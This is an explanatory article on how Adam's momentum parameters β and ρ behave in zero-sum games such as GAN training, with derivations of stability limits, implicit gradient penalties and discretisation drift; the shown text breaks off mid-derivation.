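# Adam in zero-sum games: why the effects of momentum can reverse

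## What is a zero-sum game, and how is Adam used to train one?

Adam is an optimisation algorithm that adjusts a neural network's parameters step by step, using the gradients of a function that measures the network's error. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed it to minimise one such function, and that remains its main use. Some models, though, are trained through a contest between two networks. The best known are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images or other data and the other classifies samples as real or generated. This contest is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one network minimises a function and the other maximises it. Practitioners usually train both networks with Adam. Adam has two averaging parameters, and most of the advice on setting them comes from minimisation. Theory published in 2026 suggests that much of that advice should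 be reversed in strongly coupled games.

### Two players and one function

A zero-sum game has two players who share a function f(x, y). One player controls the parameters x and lowers f; the other controls y and raises it. Whatever one gains the other loses, hence the name. The problem is

```
min over x, max over y, of f(x, y)
```

and many authors call it a min-max or minimax problem for that reason. A "player" here is only a block of parameters together with the rule that updates it.

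The usual solution is a local Nash equilibrium, a pair (x\*, y\*) at which neither player can gain by making a small change alone. Formally, f(x, y\*) ≥ f(x\*, y\*) for every x close enough to x\*, and f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) for every y close enough to y\*. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that finding global equilibria is unrealistic when the players are neural networks, for much the same reason that gradient descent cannot guarantee a global minimum. If f is smooth, both gradients are zero at a local Nash equilibrium, and f has no downward curvature along x and no upward curvature along y.

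The GAN fits this template directly. In the version that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced, a generator G turns random noise z into a sample, and a discriminator D maps a sample to the probability that it came from the real data. The shared function is

```
f = E[log D(real sample)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]
```

where E denotes an average. The discriminator's parameters play the role of y and the generator's the role of x. If both networks could represent any function at all, the game would have one solution: the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, D outputs 1/2 everywhere, and f equals −log 4.

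According to Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), this is not treated as a single minimisation because each player's loss depends on both sets of parameters, but each player controls only its own. A step that lowers one player's loss can raise the other's, and the two players can keep undoing each other's progress.

Real GANs fit the definition of a zero-sum game less neatly than the formula suggests. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated samples with high confidence, and the generator's gradient almost disappears. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead. This "non-saturating" version has the same fixed point, but the players no longer share one function, so the game is not strictly zero-sum. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) also point out in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*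 that an equilibrium may not exist, because the costs are not convex. Most of the theory still assumes a shared f and an equilibrium.

### From gradient descent-ascent to Adam

The simplest training rule for a zero-sum game is gradient descent-ascent (GDA):

```
xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − h ∇x f(xₙ, yₙ)
yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + h ∇y f(xₙ, yₙ)
```

Here n is the step number, h is the step size, and ∇x f and ∇y f are the gradients of f with respect to x and y. Each line is ordinary gradient descent, except that the second has a plus sign.

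Adam descent-ascent (Adam-DA) replaces each raw gradient with a ratio of two running averages. In the form that Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, analyse, all averages start at zero and the update reads:

```
x-player:
  gₙ    = ∇x f(xₙ, yₙ)
  mₙ₊₁  = β mₙ + (1 − β) gₙ
  vₙ₊₁  = ρ vₙ + (1 − ρ) gₙ²
  xₙ₊₁  = xₙ − h · [mₙ₊₁ / (1 − βⁿ⁺¹)] / √(vₙ₊₁ / (1 − ρⁿ⁺¹) + ε)

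y-player:
  g′ₙ   = ∇y f(xₙ, yₙ)
  m′ₙ₊₁ = β m′ₙ + (1 − β) g′ₙ
  v′ₙ₊₁ = ρ v′ₙ + (1 − ρ) (g′ₙ)²
  yₙ₊₁  = yₙ + h · [m′ₙ₊₁ / (1 − βⁿ⁺¹)] / √(v′ₙ₊₁ / (1 − ρⁿ⁺¹) + ε)
```

All the squares, roots and divisions act on each coordinate separately, so every parameter has its own m and v.

The line for m is the first-order momentum. A gradient from k steps ago enters m with weight (1 − β)βᵏ, so β sets how quickly the influence of old gradients fades. At β = 0, m is just the current gradient, and at β = 0.9 it averages over roughly the last ten. Kingma and Ba allow β from 0 up to 1. Feng and colleagues let it range over (−1, 1), because work on GANs has given people a reason to try negative values. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2019) documents a falling trend in the momentum values used in GAN papers and then tests negative ones. At β = −0.5, m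 is 1.5 times the current gradient, minus 0.75 times the previous one, plus 0.375 times the one before that, and so on, so each step partly cancels the direction of the last.

The line for v does the same with squared gradients, and ρ (second-order momentum) controls how quickly old values fade. Dividing by the square root of v removes the scale of the gradient, so multiplying f by a hundred would not change the steps, apart from the effect of ε. As a result, h in Adam, unlike in GDA, is roughly the largest distance any parameter moves in one step, whatever the size of the gradient.

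Because m and v start at zero, the early averages are too small. Dividing m by 1 − βⁿ⁺¹ and v by 1 − ρⁿ⁺¹ corrects this, and is called bias correction. On the first step, the corrected ratio is g/√(g² + ε), which is close to +1 or −1, so each parameter moves by about h. Without the correction, this step would be about three times as large at the default values of Kingma and Ba (β = 0.9, ρ = 0.999). The correction fades as n grows, within tens of steps for β = 0.9 but only over thousands for ρ = 0.999.

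The remaining parameter, ε, guards against division by zero. Kingma and Ba add it outside the root, with a default of 10⁻⁸, while Feng and colleagues put it inside. At that value, the denominator cannot fall below 10⁻⁴ if ε is inside the root, or below 10⁻⁸ if it is outside. Near an equilibrium, the gradients shrink towards zero, v becomes negligible next to ε, and with ε inside the root the denominator settles at √ε. Adam-DA then behaves like GDA with momentum and a step size of h/√ε. So ε, which most users leave at its default, affects whether the algorithm converges once it is close to the equilibrium.

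Both updates above are simultaneous, meaning the two players compute their gradients at the same point (xₙ, yₙ). In an alternating update, x moves first and y then uses the gradient at (xₙ₊₁, yₙ). The original GAN algorithm alternates between discriminator and generator steps, whereas Goodfellow, in his tutorial, recommends simultaneous steps, one for each player, which he describes as working best in late 2016. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, say that practitioners mostly use alternating updates, while theorists mostly study simultaneous ones because they are easier to analyse.

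### The game f(x, y) = xy

The smallest example of what goes wrong in a game has one number per player and f(x, y) = xy. The gradient in x is y, the gradient in y is x, and the only equilibrium is the origin. (It is a slightly odd one: once y = 0, the value of f is zero whatever x does, so the definition holds with equality.)

When gradient descent minimises f(x) = x²/2, each step multiplies x by 1 − h, so x converges to the minimum for any step size h between 0 and 2. In the game, by contrast, the players' combined direction of travel from (x, y) is (−y, x). This is at right angles to the line from the origin, so no part of the motion points towards the equilibrium. With infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium for ever at their starting radius. Letcher and colleagues describe this as a conservation law, with x² + y² in the role that energy has in mechanics.

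Finite steps make matters worse, since a straight step along the tangent of a circle always ends outside it. One step of simultaneous GDA gives

```
(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)
```

because the cross terms cancel. The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by the factor 1 + h² at every step. At h = 0.1 that is one per cent per step, and the distance doubles about every 140 steps. A smaller h slows the drift and never reverses it, so no step size makes simultaneous GDA converge here. Noise has nothing to do with it; the gradients are exact. With alternating updates, the 2018 paper by Gidel and colleagues shows, the pair stays at a bounded distance but does not converge either.

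The same paper obtains a game of this kind from a Wasserstein GAN (a variant with a different loss) by making both networks linear, so the example is less artificial than it looks. The general form is the bilinear game f(x, y) = xᵀAy, where A is a matrix. It couples the two players' variables but has no curvature in either player's own variables.

### Pull and rotation

Most games have some of each. To separate them, take the velocity (−∇x f, ∇y f), the direction in which GDA moves the pair, and differentiate it at the equilibrium. The result is the Jacobian, a matrix J that describes the motion nearby:

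```
J = [ −∇²xx f   −∇²xy f ]
    [  ∇²yx f    ∇²yy f ]
```

Letcher and colleagues split the Jacobian of any game into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part. In a zero-sum game, S consists of the two diagonal blocks, which contain each player's own curvature, and the antisymmetric part consists of the two off-diagonal blocks, which contain the coupling between the players. *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games* (Wang and Chizat, 2023) calls these the "potential" and "interaction" components. Its matrix is −J, so the signs in its results are reversed. In a minimisation problem, the Jacobian is minus the matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and the dynamics do not rotate.

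Both effects appear in the game f(x, y) = (a/2)x² + bxy − (a/2)y², with a and b positive. Its Jacobian has rows (−a, −b) and (b, −a) and eigenvalues −a ± ib. With infinitely small steps, (x, y) spirals inward: its distance to the equilibrium shrinks like e^(−at) while it turns at b radians per unit of time. For any complex pair of eigenvalues −a ± ib, a is likewise the rate of pull and b the rate of rotation. For f = xy, a is 0 and b is 1.

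When the players have different curvatures, a can differ from the curvature of either one. If only x has curvature, as in f = (α/2)x² + bxy, both eigenvalues have a = α/2 as long as b exceeds α/2. The rotation keeps moving the pair through the curved direction, so x's curvature also helps y converge. Wang and Chizat prove more generally that curvature in some of the parameters is almost always enough for GDA to converge locally at small step sizes. They also show that when the coupling is much stronger than the curvature, the speed typically depends on the average curvature, whereas in minimisation the flattest direction limits the speed.

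Rotation still lowers the largest step size at which GDA converges. One GDA step multiplies the displacement associated with such an eigenvalue by 1 − ha ± ihb, which has magnitude below 1 only if h < 2a/(a² + b²). With a = 0.1, this limit is 20 without rotation (b = 0) and about 0.2 with b = 1.

A game is interaction-dominated when the coupling between the players, b, is larger than each player's own curvature, a. Gidel and colleagues (2019) give a family of examples, which for single numbers x and y is f = αx² + (1 − α)xy − αy². The game is two separate minimisations at α = 1 and pure rotation at α = 0. Here a = 2α and b = 1 − α, so the game is interaction-dominated when α is below 1/3. Feng and colleagues require at least one eigenvalue with b > a near an equilibrium, and away from it they require the coupling blocks to dominate the curvature blocks along the whole training path. They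 regard such games as typical because a game with weak coupling is close to two minimisations. That is a reasonable choice of subject, but whether a particular GAN meets the condition has to be checked empirically.

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Feng, Ou and Wang claimed that in an interaction-dominated game, a smaller β and a larger ρ do what a larger β and a smaller ρ do in minimisation. Near an equilibrium, a smaller β lets Adam-DA converge over a wider range of step sizes, whereas in minimisation a larger β has that effect. In the game, the limit on the step size near an equilibrium does not depend on ρ. Over the whole course of training, a smaller β and a larger ρ lead the algorithm towards regions with smaller gradients, which in minimisation calls for the opposite settings. Feng and colleagues reach the claim through a differential equation that approximates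 Adam-DA with exact gradients, and they check the part about gradient size in GAN training.

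## What do Adam's two averages do when there is one loss to minimise?

Feng and colleagues find that two effects seen in minimisation reverse in games. The first is that a larger β allows a wider range of stable step sizes. This follows from a short calculation, and measurements on neural networks agree with it. The second, the effect of β and ρ on gradient size, is less well established, because the theory behind it assumes small steps and exact gradients, and the effect can change direction with small batches of data.

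### The largest stable step

Take one parameter x and the loss f(x) = Lx²/2, which has curvature L everywhere and gradient Lx. Leave out Adam's denominator for the moment, so that only the averaged gradient remains:

```
mₙ₊₁ = β mₙ + (1 − β) L xₙ
xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − h mₙ₊₁
```

The previous step was xₙ − xₙ₋₁ = −h mₙ. Substituting this removes m:

```
xₙ₊₁ = [1 + β − (1 − β)hL] xₙ − β xₙ₋₁
```

The solutions are combinations of powers zⁿ, where z solves z² − [1 + β − (1 − β)hL] z + β = 0. So x converges to the minimum when both roots z have magnitude below 1. For any β between −1 and 1, this first fails, as h grows, when one root reaches −1. Putting z = −1 into the equation gives 2(1 + β) = (1 − β)hL, and the condition for stability is

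```
h < 2(1 + β) / ((1 − β)L) = 2r/L
```

with r = (1 + β)/(1 − β). The limit is 2/L at β = 0, 6/L at β = 0.5 and 38/L at β = 0.9. At β = −0.5 it falls to about 0.67/L.

The factor r comes from averaging the gradients. At the limit, x jumps from one side of the minimum to the other on every step, so the gradients alternate between g and −g. Their running average is (1 − β)(1 − β + β² − …)g, which equals g/r. Averaging therefore divides an alternating gradient by r and leaves a steady one unchanged, so the step can be r times larger before the jumps grow.

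How much of this counts as a benefit of momentum depends on how momentum is defined. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) also gives the limit for the older "heavy-ball" form, which omits the factor 1 − β in front of the gradient. That limit is 2(1 + β)/L, at most twice that of gradient descent. A wider stable range also does not necessarily mean faster convergence. The two roots multiply to β, so at least one has magnitude √β or more, and at β = 0.9 the error cannot, in the long run, shrink by more than about five per cent per step.

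If v varies slowly, then over a short stretch Adam is momentum with a fixed rescaling of each parameter. The limit then applies to the rescaled curvature, which is the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (the Hessian) and P is the diagonal matrix of Adam's denominators. This eigenvalue, called the preconditioned sharpness, must stay below 2r/h. The condition does not include ρ, which only controls how fast P changes.

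Very close to a minimum, if ε is inside the root, P settles at √ε and the condition becomes h < 2r√ε/L. At β = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁸ and h = 10⁻³, Adam can come to rest only where the curvature L is below 3.8. Neural networks often have much larger curvature, so in practice Adam usually keeps oscillating.

### The adaptive edge of stability

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues measured how close real training comes to the limit. They trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, computing every gradient on the full data set. The preconditioned sharpness rose and then levelled off at 2r/h, which is 38/h at β = 0.9. This happened across the step sizes and values of β they tried, and for ρ of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The only exception was at extremely small step sizes, where the sharpness sometimes levelled off below the limit. They found the same pattern with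 convolutional networks and with eight adaptive optimisers, and named it the adaptive edge of stability.

A feedback loop holds the preconditioned sharpness near its limit. When the sharpness passes the limit, the parameters start to oscillate and the gradients grow. Larger gradients raise v, which shortens the steps and brings the preconditioned sharpness back below the limit. The gradients then shrink, v decays, and the cycle starts again. The raw curvature of the loss can keep rising throughout, because the denominator grows to compensate. Plain gradient descent doesn't adjust its steps this way, and it stays out of regions where the raw curvature is much above 2/h.

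Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, proved that this loop exists on simple quadratics, where gradient descent has no such loop because the curvature is fixed. With one curved direction and Adam's default parameters, the curvature, rescaled so that the limit is 2, cannot stay below about 1.99 indefinitely. An exact cycle also exists at the limit, in which the gradient reverses on every step. Their proof needs ρ > β², which the defaults satisfy. For ρ at or below β², with β above about 0.41 and ε = 0, they construct four-step cycles that never converge even though the curvature stays below the limit. So staying below the limit 2r/h does not guarantee convergence when ρ is small compared with β.

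Their neural-network runs also suggest that the loop regulates the curvature along the direction of the rescaled gradient, rather than the preconditioned sharpness. This curvature stays close to the limit, while the preconditioned sharpness can stay well above it for long stretches, especially at β = 0. Directions of very high curvature that carry almost no gradient raise the largest eigenvalue without affecting the motion.

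*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) derives the same stability limit and shows, in a one-dimensional example, that crossing it predicts sudden jumps in the training loss. With smaller batches, the sharpness settles at a lower level. When Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer image classifier) on ImageNet, the preconditioned sharpness almost reached the full-batch limit at the largest batch size and stayed further below it at each smaller size.

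The oscillation also affects where training goes. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) models this by averaging over the oscillation. Suppose gradient descent swings by an amount d along the direction of highest curvature, around a slowly moving centre. Expanding the gradient around the centre gives three terms: the gradient at the centre, a term proportional to d, and (d²/2)∇S, where S is the highest curvature. Over a full swing the second term cancels, but the third remains because d² is never negative. So on average gradient descent also moves in the direction that reduces S, and the swings grow just large enough to hold S at 2/h. The averaged motion is described by a differential equation called the central flow, which closely tracks full-batch training on small versions of six architectures, including transformers.

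The same paper also analyses RMSProp, which is Adam with β = 0. In a simplified version with one shared denominator, the effective step at the edge is 2/S for any h and ρ. These two parameters affect only the strength of the curvature penalty. Raising ρ generally strengthens the penalty at small step sizes and weakens it at large ones.

Central flows did not originally cover momentum. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) added it by treating each pair of successive iterates as a rod with a centre and a length. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) reports that this first version could not follow Adam into the oscillating regime and had to start inside it. Its reformulated flows follow the transition, and the preconditioned sharpness of both the real iterates and the new rod flow stays within a few per cent of the limit.

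### Backward error analysis

Finite steps have a subtler effect when they are small enough that training does not oscillate. Gradient descent approximately follows the smooth flow dx/dt = −∇f(x), but each straight step departs slightly from the curved path. Backward error analysis, a method from numerical analysis, finds a different smooth equation that the discrete steps follow more closely. The difference between the two equations can then be interpreted as a hidden change to the loss.

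For gradient descent the calculation takes a few lines. Suppose the better equation is dx/dt = −∇f + h·c(x), with c unknown. Differentiating once more gives d²x/dt² = ∇²f ∇f, up to terms of order h. A Taylor expansion over a time h then gives

```
x(h) = x − h∇f + h² [ c + ½ ∇²f ∇f ] + terms of order h³
```

One step of gradient descent is x − h∇f exactly, so the square bracket must vanish. Hence c = −½ ∇²f ∇f, which equals −¼ ∇‖∇f‖², and

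```
dx/dt = −∇f − (h/4) ∇‖∇f‖² = −∇[ f + (h/4)‖∇f‖² ]
```

Gradient descent therefore behaves as if the loss contained a penalty on the squared size of its gradient. This effect is called implicit gradient regularisation because the penalty is not explicitly added to the loss. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, credit the result to Barrett and Dherin (2021).

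On the quadratic loss Lx²/2 with hL = 0.2, one step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.8. The plain flow multiplies it by 0.819 and the corrected flow by 0.803, so the correction removes most of the error. Once hL exceeds 1, gradient descent jumps across the minimum, which no smooth flow in one dimension can do. Backward error analysis therefore fails for this loss at half the stability limit, whereas full-batch training of networks tends to settle near the limit itself.

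Momentum strengthens the penalty. For averaged momentum the corrected equation is

```
dx/dt = −∇[ f + (h/4) · (1+β)/(1−β) · ‖∇f‖² ]
```

which is a rescaled form of the heavy-ball result that Ghosh and colleagues (2023) read as implicit regularisation. At β = 0.9 the penalty is 19 times that of gradient descent at the same h.

This happens because m is out of date. The average age of the gradients in m is β/(1 − β) steps, or nine steps at β = 0.9. Since x was travelling downhill, the gradient k steps ago was approximately ∇f + kh ∇²f ∇f. Averaging over ages adds (h/2)·β/(1 − β)·∇‖∇f‖² to the gradient. The finite step itself contributes another h/4, so the penalty's total coefficient is (h/4)·r, where r is the same factor that sets the stability limit.

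### Adam's coefficient K

The average in Adam's denominator is also out of date, and it has the opposite effect to the one in the numerator. The result of Cattaneo and colleagues follows from the same reasoning about how old the gradients in each average are.

Let gⱼ be the gradient for parameter j, and let ‖∇f‖₁ be the sum of the absolute values of all the gradients. Suppose ε is negligible and the gradients change slowly. Each parameter then moves by about h per step in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. Retracing that motion, gⱼ was approximately gⱼ + kh·Dⱼ k steps ago, where Dⱼ is the derivative of ‖∇f‖₁ with respect to xⱼ. Averaging over ages gives

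```
m   ≈  gⱼ  + h · β/(1−β) · Dⱼ
√v  ≈ |gⱼ| + h · ρ/(1−ρ) · Dⱼ · sign(gⱼ)
```

Dividing, and keeping only terms of first order in h,

```
m/√v ≈ { gⱼ + h [ β/(1−β) − ρ/(1−ρ) ] Dⱼ } / |gⱼ|
```

The square bracket is half of K(β, ρ) = (1+β)/(1−β) − (1+ρ)/(1−ρ). The finite step itself adds nothing here, because the speed of each parameter is constant as long as no gradient changes sign. Adam therefore follows

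```
dxⱼ/dt = −{ gⱼ + (h/2) · K(β, ρ) · ∂‖∇f‖₁/∂xⱼ } / |gⱼ|
```

as if the loss were f + (h/2)K‖∇f‖₁. K is twice the difference between the average ages of the gradients in m and in v. If gradients have been shrinking, the old, larger values in m lengthen the step, and the old, larger values in v shorten it.

When β = ρ, the two effects cancel and K is zero. When β is above ρ, K is positive and Adam has a penalty on gradient size, as gradient descent does. When β is below ρ, K is negative and the extra term works against shrinking the gradients, which Cattaneo and colleagues call anti-regularisation. Adam's defaults, β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, give average ages of 9 and 999 steps, so K = −1980. With β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.95, a common choice of ρ for training large language models, K is only −20.

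The sign also depends on ε, because the full formula replaces K by K + (1+ρ)/(1−ρ) · ε/(gⱼ² + ε). The added term is negligible when the gradient is much larger than √ε. When the gradient is much smaller than √ε, the term cancels the ρ part of K and leaves only the momentum penalty on ‖∇f‖². At the defaults, the coefficient for a parameter changes sign when its gradient falls to about a tenth of √ε, which is 10⁻⁵ if ε = 10⁻⁸ is added inside the square root. Adam therefore has the usual penalty only at the very end of training, or with an unusually large ε.

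The theorem behind this applies to losses with bounded derivatives up to fourth order. Over any fixed span of time (the number of steps multiplied by h), it bounds Adam's distance from the smooth path by a constant times h². The constant depends on β, ρ and ε, and it grows without bound as ε goes to zero. The derivation also shows that at ρ = 0.999 the approximation requires the gradients to hardly change over about a thousand steps, which is a strong requirement for a neural network.

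In this literature, a region is called "flatter" when ‖∇f‖₁ is small, because if each parameter moves by at most a small distance s, the loss can rise by at most about s‖∇f‖₁. Flatness in this sense refers to slope, whereas work on the edge of stability measures curvature.

### Tests of the penalty

Cattaneo and colleagues first checked the direction of the effect on a loss with two parameters, ½(3/2 − 2x₁x₂)², which is zero along a curve. Raising β moved Adam's path towards smaller gradients, and raising ρ moved it away from them. A larger step size moved the path towards smaller gradients when β was above ρ and towards larger ones when ρ was above β.

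They then trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam for at least two to three thousand epochs. With β fixed at 0.99, a larger ρ went with larger gradients and lower test accuracy. With ρ fixed at 0.999, a larger β went with smaller gradients and higher accuracy. Convolutional networks and vision transformers showed similar patterns. The theory should describe these settings best, since they kept β and ρ fairly close together to avoid violent spikes in the loss.

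Other full-batch evidence on ρ points the other way. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 until the loss reached 0.1. Adam found solutions with higher curvature when ρ was small, and the models trained with larger ρ generalised better. The two findings about flatness can both be true, since one concerns slope and the other curvature. But the findings about test accuracy conflict, and the experiments differ in too many ways to say why.

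The gradient penalty may also contribute little to ordinary training. In an appendix to the central-flow paper, Cohen and colleagues compared gradient descent on a small convolutional network with the plain flow and with the corrected one. Before the edge of stability, the plain flow was already accurate and the correction helped slightly. At the edge, where most of the difference between gradient descent and the plain flow arises, both flows failed to match gradient descent.

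The same appendix also weakens some indirect evidence that the implicit penalty improves generalisation. Some researchers have improved generalisation by adding an explicit gradient penalty to the loss, but this also lowers the curvature at which training becomes unstable, so the benefit may come from lower curvature. In one run at h = 0.01, the sharpness settled at about 78 with the explicit penalty, compared with 200 without it. Cohen and colleagues leave open the possibility that the implicit penalty matters more with momentum, which amplifies it, and they did not test Adam. Cattaneo and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of bounded derivatives may not hold near the edge.

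### Mini-batch noise

All of this assumes exact gradients. Most training uses mini-batches, small random samples of the data, and the resulting noise affects Adam's two averages differently. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) finds that enough noise reverses the effects of both β and ρ on the gradient penalty.

In stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the effect of momentum does not reverse. Noise adds a second penalty, on the variance of the gradient, which grows with β as the first penalty does. In Adam, noise adds terms that compete with K. Their size depends on the ratio of B to b, where b is the batch size and B is the "simple noise scale". B is the total variance of the gradients of single examples divided by the squared length of the full gradient. When b = B, the noise in a mini-batch gradient is about as large as the full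 gradient.

With β fixed at 0.9, raising ρ weakens the penalty if b is well above 2B, in line with the full-batch theory, and strengthens it if b is well below 2B. With ρ fixed at 0.999, raising β strengthens the penalty if b is well above B and weakens it if b is well below B. They advise keeping ρ much larger than β for small batches, as the defaults do, and setting the two equal for large ones.

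The calculation keeps only terms up to second order in the noise, replaces each parameter's noise level with one global average, and drops some terms on heuristic grounds. Cattaneo and Shigida present the result as a prediction of direction only, and their experiments agree with it. A small transformer trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, mostly generalised better with a larger ρ when batches were small, and the trend gradually reversed as batches grew. In a 280-million-parameter Llama 3 model trained on about 25 billion tokens of web text, changing ρ also had opposite effects on the slope of the loss at a small and a large batch size.

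Feng and colleagues compare games with the full-batch minimisation result of 2024. With small batches, however, minimisation also favours a smaller β and a larger ρ, as they derive for games with exact gradients. A GAN experiment with noisy gradients could therefore show that pattern because of the game or because of the noise.

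## Which differential equation does Adam follow in a zero-sum game?

When minimising a single loss, finite steps act like a hidden penalty on the size of the gradient. In a game, each player's gradient also depends on the other player's position, so one player's steps change both gradients. The equation for Adam-DA keeps the coefficient K(β, ρ) from minimisation, but K now multiplies the difference between the two players' gradient sizes. The source of this difference is easier to derive for GDA, which has no running averages.

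### Discretisation drift in GDA

As the step size shrinks, GDA approaches the flow

```
dx/dt = −∇x f
dy/dt =  ∇y f
```

On f = xy, this flow moves in closed circles, while GDA spirals outward. The flow misses the spiral because it matches each step only up to order h, and the outward motion is of order h². *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (Feng, Fujii and colleagues, 2025) compares a model of this kind with a corrected one on xy, and only the corrected one diverges as GDA does.

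In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations*, Qin, Wu and colleagues offer an explanation for unstable GAN training based on the same gap. They show that for common GAN losses the exact flow converges near an equilibrium unless part of the motion is pure rotation, and that the speed of rotation does not affect the rate of convergence. They therefore suspect that the instability comes from taking finite steps. In their toy game, which has a weak pull toward the equilibrium and a strong rotation, GDA diverged over 200 steps of size 0.2. Heun's method, which evaluates the gradients twice per step to follow the flow more closely, converged with the same step size.

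Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, calculated the missing term and named it discretisation drift. Write z for the pair (x, y), F(z) for the velocity (−∇x f, ∇y f) and J for the matrix of derivatives of F at z. Matching the flow to one GDA step, as for gradient descent on one loss, adds the correction −(h/2)JF to F. Written out for the two players, this gives

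```
dx/dt = −∇x [ f + (h/4) ( ‖∇x f‖² − ‖∇y f‖² ) ]
dy/dt =  ∇y [ f + (h/4) ( ‖∇x f‖² − ‖∇y f‖² ) ]
```

Player x descends on the function in brackets, so the correction pushes x towards smaller ‖∇x f‖ and larger ‖∇y f‖. Player y ascends on it, so the correction pushes y the opposite way. Each player tends to shrink its own gradient, as in minimisation, and to enlarge its opponent's. Rosca and colleagues call these effects the self terms and the interaction terms. The players still share one function if they use the same step size. With different step sizes, their corrections differ and the modified game is no longer zero-sum.

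On xy, the corrected equations are dx/dt = −y + (h/2)x and dy/dt = x + (h/2)y. The squared distance from the origin grows by a factor of e^(h²) per step. At h = 0.1 this factor is 1.01005, compared with 1.01 for GDA and exactly 1 for the plain flow. All of the outward motion comes from the interaction terms, because neither player's loss has any curvature in that player's own variable.

Drift can also make a stable equilibrium unstable. In an example from Rosca and colleagues, with a pull of 0.09 and a step size of 0.2, the plain flow converges but GDA and the corrected flow both diverge. With alternating updates, the algorithm and its corrected flow both converge. At equal step sizes, alternation flips the sign of the interaction term for the player that moves second, so that player tends to shrink both gradients.

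To test whether drift matters in practice, they trained GANs on CIFAR-10 with the zero-sum loss, using stochastic gradient descent without momentum. Simultaneous updates did much worse than both alternating updates and a fourth-order solver that has almost no drift. When they added explicit penalties that cancelled the interaction terms, simultaneous training reached the same peak Inception Score (an automatic rating of generated images) as Adam, although it needed more iterations. The effect depends on the loss. With the non-saturating generator loss, switching between simultaneous and alternating updates changed little.

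### Deriving the equation for Adam-DA

Feng and colleagues derive the Adam-DA equation in the same way, but must also account for the old gradients stored in m and v. *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2025) describes a general method for such cases, which replaces every past iterate with the current one and then adds a correction for the difference.

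Take one coordinate xⱼ, with gradient gⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ and denominator Rⱼ = √(gⱼ² + ε). Let g′ and R′ be the same quantities for y. To lowest order, xₛ moves at velocity −gₛ/Rₛ and yₛ at velocity g′ₛ/R′ₛ. So k steps ago xₛ was larger by kh·gₛ/Rₛ, and yₛ was smaller by kh·g′ₛ/R′ₛ. Expanding the old gradient around the present point gives

```
gⱼ (k steps ago) = gⱼ + kh Dⱼ + terms of order h²

Dⱼ = Σₛ (∂²f/∂xⱼ∂xₛ) gₛ/Rₛ  −  Σₛ (∂²f/∂xⱼ∂yₛ) g′ₛ/R′ₛ
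```

The sum over x is the change that x's own movement caused, and the sum over y is the change that the opponent caused. Both simplify with a smoothed version of the sum of absolute values, ‖g‖₁,ε = Σₛ √(gₛ² + ε). Its derivative with respect to gₛ is gₛ/Rₛ, so by the chain rule

```
Dⱼ = ∂N/∂xⱼ     with   N = ‖∇x f‖₁,ε − ‖∇y f‖₁,ε
```

N has a minus sign because x descends while y ascends. The rest of the calculation is the same as for minimizing a single loss.

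Next, sum the weights. After n + 1 gradients, the bias-corrected average m̂ gives the gradient from k steps ago the weight (1 − β)βᵏ/(1 − βⁿ⁺¹). The average age of the gradients in m̂ is therefore

```
A(β) = β/(1−β) − (n+1)βⁿ⁺¹/(1−βⁿ⁺¹)
```

and the average age in v̂ is A(ρ), the same expression with ρ in place of β. Hence, to first order in h,

```
m̂ = gⱼ  + h A(β) Dⱼ
v̂ = gⱼ² + 2h A(ρ) gⱼ Dⱼ

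m̂/√(v̂+ε) = gⱼ/Rⱼ + h (Dⱼ/Rⱼ) [ A(β) − A(ρ) gⱼ²/Rⱼ² ]
```

Now look for an equation of the form dxⱼ/dt = −gⱼ/Rⱼ + h·aⱼ. Over a time h its solution moves by

```
−h gⱼ/Rⱼ + h² aⱼ + (h²/2) · d²xⱼ/dt²
```

The terms of order h already agree with Adam's step. For the terms of order h², the acceleration is needed. The gradient gⱼ changes at the rate −Dⱼ, and g/√(g² + ε) has slope ε/R³, so the acceleration is εDⱼ/Rⱼ³. Setting the order-h² terms equal gives

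```
aⱼ = −(Dⱼ / 2Rⱼ) [ 2A(β) − 2A(ρ) gⱼ²/Rⱼ² + ε/Rⱼ² ]
```

As n grows, the start-up terms containing βⁿ⁺¹ and ρⁿ⁺¹ die away, and the average ages settle at β/(1−β) and ρ/(1−ρ). Substituting these values turns the square bracket into the quantity Mⱼ below. The calculation for y is the same apart from the sign of its steps. The result is

```
dxⱼ/dt = −{ gⱼ  + (h/2) Mⱼ  ∂N/∂xⱼ } / √(gⱼ² + ε)
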